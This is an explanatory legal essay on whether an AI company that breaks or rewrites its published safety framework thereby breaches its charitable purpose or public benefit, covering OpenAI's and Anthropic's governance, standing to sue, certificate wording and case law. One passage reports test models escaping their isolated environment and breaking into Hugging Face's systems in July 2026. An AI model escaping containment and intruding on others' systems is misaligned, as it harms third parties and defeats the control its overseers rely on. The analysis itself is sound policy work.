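# Whether Breaching a Published AI Safety Framework Breaches a Charitable Purpose or Public Benefit

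## Safety frameworks, charities and public benefit corporations

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the protections it will put in place before releasing a model that has them. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have a public mission in their founding legal documents. A charity controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a kind of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. If either company breaks its framework, or rewrites it to allow a release that the old text ruled out, it can naturally be accused of betraying its mission. Whether it has also breached the mission in law is harder to answer, and depends mostly on the corporate and charity law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated,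 and of California, where both have their headquarters.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic announced in October 2024, a model would cross one threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would then have to apply a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It planned for the package to include limits on who could use the model, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, a quick response to "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's refusals), and tighter control over the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

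The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set an explicit rule for release that a company could clearly break. Anthropic could deploy a model past the threshold only after it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

A company can also change such a rule. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026 on the policy's web page, including a "comprehensive rewrite" in February 2026, and describes the policy as "a living document". OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, likewise ties levels of capability to safeguards.

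### Charitable purposes, public benefits and who can enforce them

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, names its purpose. If that purpose is charitable, the law dedicates the nonprofit's assets to it. Directors may not divide a surplus among themselves or spend the nonprofit's money on an unrelated goal, however worthy.

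A PBC is a business, with stockholders who expect a return. Its certificate must name a specific public benefit as well, and its directors must balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people whom the company affects. But the law does not lock the company's assets up for the benefit in the way it locks up a charity's. (The names are a trap here. California calls its ordinary charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are a different thing from a Delaware PBC.)

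Directors of both kinds of corporation owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation rather than for their own gain, which in a charity means acting for the charitable purpose. Courts give directors considerable latitude when judging whether they have met these duties, especially the duty of care.

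This matters little unless someone has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and standing differs sharply between charities and public benefit corporations. A charity has no stockholders to complain, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries whom the attorney general represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". California law gives its own attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charities in the state. Fellow directors can usually sue as well, but ordinary members of the public cannot.

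In a PBC, stockholders hold these rights. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of the company's governance, says that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone else. In Delaware, only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over the balancing. So the people a PBC's mission is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. Someone injured by a released model might have an ordinary claim for that injury, but not a claim about the mission.

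### Which documents bind a company

A safety framework is one document among many, and not a high-ranking one. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Document | Who can change it | What follows if the company acts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature | The act is unlawful, whatever the company's own papers allow |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board, normally with a stockholder vote where there are stockholders, and a new filing with the state | A court can stop the act or undo it |
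| Bylaws (internal rules on boards, votes and officers) | The board or the stockholders, within the limits of the certificate | A court can stop the act or undo it |
| Contract | The parties together | The other party can sue |
| Board resolution | The board, by another vote | Officers answer to the board, which can also forgive them |
| Published policy | The company, by whatever steps it has set itself | Nothing, by itself |
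| Public statement | The speaker | Nothing, by itself, though a misleading statement can break securities or consumer law |

The order in the middle of the table is only approximate. A board cannot release the company from a contract by voting to, and it cannot sign a contract to do what the certificate forbids. A document near the bottom can also gain legal force from one nearer the top. If a certificate named the safety framework, or a statute obliged the company to follow it, breaching the framework would also breach the certificate or the statute. The public benefit in Anthropic's certificate is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its wording does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy.

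A recent example from the bottom row is Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up. Most frameworks demand less than this, but Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes the company's measures as "voluntary actions". Under corporate law, a company can end a voluntary pause when it likes.

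### How OpenAI and Anthropic are built

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that part of the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. Only the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Both have the purpose that OpenAI calls its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the whole group develops and releases models, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. According to the Delaware Department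 of Justice, the committee can halt a release even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware made these terms a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted them. OpenAI also signed a separate memorandum with California's attorney general.

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC with no charity above it. One of its stockholders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold another single share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else stockholders decide, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It is unclear how firm the Trust's control is. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on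 the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October 2026 the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. Its directors were therefore equal in number to the others, and the chief executive had the casting vote. The 2023 account also describes "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

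Only Anthropic's shares trade publicly. They opened on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Public investors got little power, because their class of stock can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But they did become stockholders, the people who can sue a PBC's directors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In a September interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year and defended the company's complicated structure on the ground that the mission may call for decisions that are not obviously good for shareholders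 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation with no legal mission to benefit humanity, although its DeepMind laboratory also professes to build AI "to benefit humanity". Lévesque compares all three companies and concludes that each ultimately resolves conflicts in favor of financial interest, whatever its legal form. If that is right, the legal question is more pressing, because a mission that does not guide a company's own decisions can only matter if someone outside the company can enforce it.

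### The argument in five premises

The claim that a company breaches its mission by breaking its safety framework sounds like a single thought. It is really a chain of five premises:

1. The company's legal purpose includes safety.
2. The safety framework states what that purpose requires.
3. The company broke the framework.
4. The decision to do so lay outside the directors' discretion.
5. Someone with standing can prove it.

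The claim needs every premise to hold, and each can fail while the others hold. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the conclusion has a chance of about 17%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent. For example, proof that directors knowingly broke a rule they believed the mission required would also help to show that they had acted outside their discretion. Still, someone who finds every premise plausible can easily be far too confident in the conclusion.

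The stated purpose seems to be the strongest link between a company's safety framework and its legal duties. Delaware's attorney general describes OpenAI's mission as including the safe development of the technology, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation includes the word "responsible". But both purposes also include benefit to humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that withholding a useful model does more harm than releasing it.

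The step from the purpose to the framework is more doubtful. A framework is a company's working estimate of what safety requires, and the mission may require more or less than that. The terms that OpenAI accepted in Delaware seem to reflect this, since they allow a committee to block a release that the thresholds permit. The committee would not need that power if meeting the thresholds always satisfied the mission. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development where its policy does not require a pause. A company could therefore betray its purpose while fully complying with its framework, or breach the framework without betraying its purpose.

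Some breaches are trivial. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under its own policy, including a round of evaluations it finished three days late. Nobody would sue over that delay as an abandonment of the mission. For more serious matters, it is often hard to establish that a breach happened at all, because the thresholds call for judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company disclosed on November 10, 2026 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. A plaintiff who had to prove the date on which a duty arose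 would find it difficult.

If the company amends its framework before releasing the model, there may be no breach. The plaintiff must then challenge the amendment itself, which is a different and probably weaker case.

Directors also have discretion, so they can make bad decisions without breaching a duty if they decide honestly, on proper information and without a personal stake. The PBC form gives them more to weigh. Anthropic described it in 2023 as "legal latitude" to consider the wider effects of deploying a system alongside stockholders' financial interests. That latitude protects a board that delays a profitable model, but it also largely protects one that releases a risky model after weighing the danger.

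A claim that is sound on all these points still needs a plaintiff. The main people who could sue over OpenAI's charitable mission are two elected officials with limited staff and many other duties. At Anthropic, the plaintiffs would be stockholders, most of whom bought shares hoping the company would sell more of its models. Any plaintiff will also need the test results, staff warnings and minutes of the meeting at which the directors decided, and the company will hold nearly all of this evidence at the outset.

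## What a purpose such as "benefit all of humanity" legally requires

Whether a company has strayed from its mission depends first on the exact words of its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has changed that wording since its founding. In the certificate it filed in December 2015, the nonprofit gave its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It added that the technology would benefit the public, and that it would seek to make technology open source "when applicable". A copy of the certificate accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry.

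OpenAI's present purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The footnotes in the letter's PDF, *OpenAI's Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2025), date this wording to April 2020. OpenAI disclaims "the private gain of any person" in both the 2015 and 2020 versions. The 2015 certificate also made OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes.

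Anthropic's specific public benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit ...", according to AI Lab Watch's blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which is based on copies from the State of Delaware. Willison (2026) found that the first certificate, from 2021, also included the word "responsibly" but ended with "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

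The difference in wording between the two clauses would matter in court. OpenAI's clause names a result and leaves open how to reach it, while Anthropic's names an activity and a way of doing it. A plaintiff against OpenAI's nonprofit might have to argue about AI's long-term effect on humanity, whereas a plaintiff against Anthropic could argue about whether the company behaved responsibly in a particular month, which is much easier to prove. But Anthropic's clause has less legal force, because the directors must balance the benefit it names against other interests.

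### Other statements of the mission

OpenAI has described its aims in many other documents, often in warmer language, but none of these can amend the certificate. In the 2017 registration form, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and it repeated this in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020). A contract with investors, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), gives the mission as "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) traced the wording on the tax forms year by year and showed that it changed repeatedly, most recently when OpenAI dropped the word "safely".

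The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on the company's website. It can be mistaken for the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation because American lawyers often call such a certificate a "charter". In the Charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) and promises to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) takes the Mission from the nonprofit's certificate and describes the Charter as the principles for carrying it out.

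OpenAI's lawyers have been less careful to separate its legal purpose from its strategy. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, cites the Charter both for the mission and for the statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The mission is also in the certificate, so citing the Charter for it makes no legal difference. The statement about the cutting edge is a view about strategy, which a board could abandon without changing the purpose.

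### How courts read a broad purpose

A court starts with the plain text of the clause. If the text leaves real doubt, the court can look at the other founding documents, how the organization has behaved, and what it told donors and regulators.

Two California cases show how a specific purpose can constrain a charity's board. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court let dissenting trustees sue to stop their board from turning an osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. Its articles mentioned charity among the sick as well as running a hospital, so the plan had some support in the text. The appeals court still refused to allow it, because the charity had been set up to run a hospital and had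 done so for decades. Both boards wanted to do something charitable, but their plans were open to challenge because their charities had more specific purposes. OpenAI's purpose names nothing as concrete as a hospital.

Both sides of the OpenAI dispute have argued in this order. The open letter's signatories asked the attorneys general to apply the plain text, and offered the founders' statements as support if the text seemed ambiguous. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) used the founders' emails to explain its old promise of open source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had written in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the group got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk had agreed. A court would probably give private emails like these less weight than what OpenAI told the public when it was raising money.

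The looser statements of the mission are therefore evidence of what the binding words mean. The registration form, the tax return and the investors' contract all refer to "safe" AI, which suggests that OpenAI itself understood "benefits" to include safety. Its lawyers' letter also supports this reading, because it described the mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity".

A charitable purpose can be valid however broad it is. A private trust generally fails if its beneficiaries can't be identified, because nobody could then enforce it. But a charity must serve the public or an indefinite part of it, so the attorney general enforces it. Courts have long accepted purposes as broad as relieving poverty or advancing education, and "all of humanity" is the largest possible class of beneficiaries. A valid purpose can still give a court very little basis for finding that a particular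 decision breached it.

### The statutory definition of public benefit

For a PBC, section 362(b) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effects can be of almost any kind, including medical, scientific, economic or technological.

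The words in parentheses make preventing harm a public benefit in its own right, so a company could name the prevention of AI accidents as its only benefit. They also mean that a company can promote a public benefit in ways other than shipping products.

But the definition governs what a company may put in its certificate, not every decision it makes later. A positive effect on one category of people is enough to meet the definition, and it has no rule for subtracting harm to everyone else.

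Section 362(a) describes every PBC as intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". So OpenAI Group PBC is subject to a standard of responsibility that its Mission does not mention. This standard may add little, because under the next sentence of the statute, a PBC meets it through the same balancing that its directors must already do.

### Whether anyone can enforce so broad a mission

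Skeptics argue that a board can justify almost any choice under a purpose this broad. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic's structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The statute supports them, because although a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, its own board sets the objectives and the standards of measurement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, made a related argument to Fortune about OpenAI, saying that it will be hard to hold the boards of its nonprofit and its PBC accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it.

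OpenAI's own letter is good evidence for the skeptics. In it, the company's lawyers described a wide range of activities as serving the mission: free access to ChatGPT, shares in the business for employees, the partnership with Microsoft, a restructuring to attract investors, and grants to universities. All of these may serve it, but if the same mission can justify both giving the product away and raising billions from investors who expect a return, it is hard to think of a commercial decision that it would forbid.

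The lawyers also pointed to the facts of the cases cited against them. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), for example, a nonprofit had allegedly handed its assets to its own members for nothing. Taking a charity's property is much easier to prove than pursuing its goals badly. An unsafe release does not take property from the charity, so such precedents give a plaintiff little help.

The critics reply that even a broad purpose excludes some things. Much of their argument depends on the word "ensure" in OpenAI's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The open letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the "true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers at one point restated the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Under that wording, anything that slows OpenAI down seems to hinder the mission. But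 if the mission is to ensure a good outcome, building AGI is one means among several, and the board has to ask whether it is still a good one. The certificate uses "ensure", so the critics have the better reading on this point.

That doesn't yet establish what a court should forbid, so the letter relies on a rule from Delaware case law that an act posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is contrary to its certificate and therefore *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Under this rule, a court has to decide only whether the evidence shows that a particular act clearly threatens the goal, not which path is best for humanity. Even a purpose as broad as OpenAI's can support some findings of that kind.

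The earlier *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relied on narrower wording. In it, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued that OpenAI had illegally diverted its assets when it removed open source from its purpose clause. They said that under *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), money donated before the amendment remained tied to the old purpose. The claim rested on a definite term, although the qualifier "when applicable" weakens it considerably. But a charity firmly bound to publish its technology might have to publish something dangerous, and the petitioners themselves conceded that there is reason for concern about open source AI. OpenAI's current purpose is broad, which makes it hard to enforce but also lets it adapt to risks that nobody foresaw in 2015.

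Ebrahim's objection also has an answer. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the PBC's directors would consider only the Mission when deciding on safety and security. That term would make no sense if the Mission had nothing to do with safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also made putting OpenAI's "public safety mission" before profit a priority of her review (Delaware News, 2025). This evidence shows that safety falls within the purpose, but not how much safety the purpose requires.

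A court could not read "all" to mean that every person must gain from every release, because any powerful technology will leave somebody worse off. It could read the word to mean that everyone should get some share of the benefits, or that humanity as a whole should come out ahead. OpenAI's lawyers leaned toward the first of these two readings when they cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users. The readings could give different results for a dangerous model released free of charge, which might spread its benefits very widely but do far more harm than good overall.

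"Responsibly" is easier for a court to apply. Judges and juries routinely apply similar standards, such as whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care. With surgeons, though, they can look to the profession's settled practice. The closest equivalent for advanced AI is the set of frameworks that the companies have written for themselves.

Fixing the vague wording would also not fix the lack of a plaintiff, or vice versa. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) argued that an AI company can make its social mission credible only by giving outsiders powers they can actually use.

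### Three test cases

The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to two programs. One uses AI to speed up medical breakthroughs, and the other is for "AI resilience", which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes as maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks. Both fit the purpose comfortably. If the Foundation instead spent a billion dollars on a good cause unrelated to AI, such as an opera house, that would not fit, and the wording of the purpose would almost be enough to decide the case.

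The Foundation's one decent defense would be that its money comes from AI, so spending it on the public is a way of making AI benefit everyone. *Queen of Angels* suggests that this defense would probably cover some general grants while the Foundation continued to oversee OpenAI's technology, but would not allow it to give up that oversight and become an ordinary grant-maker. OpenAI's original restructuring plan, of December 2024, was rather like that, leaving the nonprofit to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

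Anthropic has more freedom because Delaware lets ordinary businesses give to charity. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, Ortutay reported, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The founders' gifts are personal and have no bearing on whether the company develops AI responsibly.

The wording of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's purposes allows the company to withhold a useful model because it fears the consequences. OpenAI's purpose does not oblige it to sell anything, and in its Charter it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaigners behind the open letter, concludes that the mission might sometimes *require* OpenAI not to compete. Anthropic's purpose refers to developing and maintaining AI, but not to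 releasing it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that a public benefit charter is meant to spare directors the position of Twitter's board in 2022. He said Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

The phrase "all of humanity" sets an outer limit on what OpenAI can withhold from the public. If OpenAI kept back its best model, saying it was too dangerous to release, while using it to enrich its investors, the phrase would count against OpenAI.

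The hardest case is the release of a model that the company knows carries a severe risk. Suppose its tests show that the model would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and the planned safeguards aren't ready. If the directors believe that the release will leave humanity worse off, they are acting against either company's purpose, however it is read. But directors will hardly ever believe that, or admit it. They will say that the model will also help to cure diseases, that the risk is small, or that a rival will soon release something similar. The wording of OpenAI's clause doesn't settle whether such reasons are good enough. Anthropic's clause includes the word "responsibly", and releasing the model without the safeguards sounds irresponsible in plain English, but a court could not tell from that word how much risk is too much.

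OpenAI's critics faced the same difficulty after a serious incident in July 2026, when models the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but had advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaigners asked whether OpenAI had considered only its mission, but they based their detailed criticisms on the agreements with the attorneys general and the Preparedness Framework, which set out duties specific enough to check.

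## Whether a safety policy adopted by a board becomes part of the purpose

It is easier to check whether a company followed its framework's rules than whether it pursued its mission, so a plaintiff's obvious argument is that the framework has become part of the mission and that breaching it therefore breaches the mission. A company could give its framework legal force in several ways, but each requires more than writing and publishing a policy, and most would create a duty separate from the mission.

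### Routes to binding force

The most secure place for a safety rule is the certificate of incorporation. Section 102(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets most provisions of a certificate depend on facts outside it, as long as the certificate clearly states how those facts affect the provisions. These facts can include the corporation's own decisions, so a company could state in its purpose clause that it develops AI in accordance with its safety framework.

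A lot would then depend on how the drafters referred to the framework. If they named a particular version, the company could not loosen the rule without amending the certificate. If they wrote "as the board may amend it", the board would keep most of its freedom and only have to follow whatever policy it had at the time. As a milder option, Delaware's PBC statute also lets the certificate or bylaws require a company to use a third party's standard when it reports on its public benefit.

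A bylaw is easier to adopt, but it is better suited to procedures than to outcomes. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have made a board reimburse certain election expenses even when the directors' fiduciary duties required them to refuse. By the same reasoning, a bylaw requiring a safety committee to review every release is more likely to be valid than one that decides in advance which models the company may release. Even a valid bylaw does not become part of the purpose. A stockholder who sued over a skipped review would be enforcing the bylaw and would not need to prove anything about the mission.

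A contract needs another party, an exchange and reasonably definite terms. A policy on a website usually lacks the first two, though a company can supply them by promising a customer or a government that it will follow the policy. (OpenAI made some safety promises to California in the 2025 memorandum.)

In *UniSuper v. News Corp.* (2005), the Delaware Court of Chancery let stockholders pursue a contract claim over a published board policy. News Corporation had announced that it would not keep a certain takeover defense for more than a year without stockholders' approval, but its board later extended one without asking them. The stockholders alleged that the company had promised them the policy in return for their votes on moving its incorporation to Delaware. Someone who bought Anthropic shares after reading its safety policy online would struggle to show a similar bargain.

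A company could also declare a trust, which requires a clear intention, not just a hope, that identified property be held for stated beneficiaries or a charitable purpose. If the OpenAI Foundation declared that it held a billion dollars in trust to pay for the tests in a named version of a safety framework, it would have to spend the money on those tests. It would need a court's permission to change the terms unless it had kept a power to amend them. An ordinary safety framework sets no property aside. OpenAI came closest to the language of trusts in its Charter, where it wrote "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but that sentence identifies no property either.

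The slowest route is long reliance. If a board treats a policy as the meaning of its purpose for many years, and tells donors and regulators so, a court may eventually read the purpose in light of that policy. The charity in *Queen of Angels* could not give up its hospital, partly because it had run one for decades. Anthropic's policy has a much shorter and less stable history, with nine versions in under three years. In October 2024 Anthropic said its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards was unchanged, but it gave up the unconditional form of that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Twenty-nine months is probably too short to fix the meaning of a corporate purpose, especially when the company said throughout that it would keep revising the policy.

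### Terms and evidence

Long reliance makes the policy evidence of what an existing term means, whereas the other routes make the policy itself a binding term. Breaking a binding term is the wrong that the plaintiff complains of, but breaking a policy that is only evidence just helps to show that the company did something else wrong, which the company can deny.

If a certificate required a company to finish a set of tests before each release, a plaintiff would need to prove only that the tests were unfinished. If the certificate instead said "responsibly" and the tests appeared only in a published framework, the plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that a responsible developer would have finished them. The company could reply that the tests were redundant or that it had run better ones. Anthropic gave a similar answer in 2024 about evaluations it finished three days late, saying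 that the delay had improved their quality. That answer is a good defense to a charge of irresponsibility, but not to a charge of missing a fixed deadline.

In accident cases, courts already treat companies' internal rules as evidence of reasonable care. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car, California's supreme court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider the police department's safe-driving bulletins as evidence of what reasonable care required. The jury remained free to decide that it required more or less. A practical reason not to make every internal rule a legal minimum is that cautious companies would then face more liability than careless ones, and their lawyers would advise them to write weaker rules.

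The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks, so a court would probably use one as evidence of what "responsibly" or "benefits all of humanity" means in practice. The weight of that evidence depends on who adopted the framework, how definite its rules are, whether the company followed them, and how closely the company tied them to the mission.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's own wording would make it harder for a court to find a binding term in its safety policy. In the first sentence of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework", and two sentences later it repeats that the policy is a living document. It keeps its goals for future safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will grade itself. It also recommends safeguards for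 the whole industry, but declines to commit to following them on its own.

Some of the policy's commitments are firmer. Anthropic undertakes to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 package for models that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the models' benefits justify those dangers. It also promises to delay development in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. The firmest duties are mostly procedural, such as publishing a Risk Report on time, and they are the easiest to check.

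Under the governance section, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation does not require consent, so the trustees cannot veto an amendment, although they can influence it through the directors they elect. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could amend a rule and release a model under the new wording on the same day.

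The policy has no separate procedure for granting exceptions, and Anthropic may not need one. The officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

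If Anthropic departs from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report, it must either return to them or track and report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next Risk Report. So a departure can comply with the policy if Anthropic properly reports it. If the company switched off a promised safeguard in March, it might not have to report this until the summer. Anthropic also says it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

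Staff can also report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public. The policy does not require Anthropic to send these notices to the Trust. The trustees get regular briefings on matters related to the Risk Reports, and since April 2026 they have been able to require an outside review of a Risk Report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

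### OpenAI's frameworks and its Charter

It is less clear which text governs OpenAI, which announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two reasons: the July break-in, and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability.

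No replacement seems to have appeared since. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as critical. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run, and called such cases "an aspirational north star". Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore still has the best claim to be in force.

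OpenAI opens that document with the Mission and presents its commitment to develop and release AI safely as the way to pursue it. This links the framework to the purpose more directly than Anthropic does in version 3.4. OpenAI is also firmer about releases. It promises not to deploy models that cross its thresholds until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

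Version 2 gives the board only a small part. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, recommends what to do about each model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Amendments follow the same process. A board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse a decision, but version 2 does not require the board to approve a change in advance. OpenAI undertakes to investigate suspected violations but has no set rule for telling the board about them. Although the terms OpenAI later accepted from the attorneys general give the committee more power, the chief executive's ability to amend version 2 makes it harder to treat the document as the board's own interpretation of the Mission.

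Astra shows how much discretion the framework's wording leaves OpenAI. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused work on Astra in August, but apparently classified the model as critical before finishing the update. That looks like a lapse but may not be a breach, because an expectation is weaker than a promise and nothing in version 2 requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards in the framework itself. A blog post might be enough, and *Path to Astra* has a section on safeguards for critical capabilities.

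OpenAI has had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, since May 2026. It wrote this framework to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. The company's lawyers oversee changes to it, and material changes go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". OpenAI must publish those changes and its reasons within 30 days. When it released the framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

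The two frameworks set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI begins both with the same Mission, so if a framework fixed what the Mission requires, the Mission would have two conflicting thresholds. It makes more sense to read each framework as a document written for a particular job, and to look to the legislation for any binding force the newer one has.

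The case for treating the Charter as a term is even weaker. OpenAI describes it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and as reflecting a strategy it had refined over two years. A strategy can change, and the Charter has no procedure for amending it. In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared it with the Charter and found that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI. A month later, OpenAI repeated the Mission, including its reference to AGI, at the start of its newer framework. Its principles had therefore changed while its purpose had not, which is hard to explain if the principles were part of the purpose. The Charter is better treated as evidence, because the 2025 memorandum ties it to the Mission.

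### Whether the board's choice of a framework binds it

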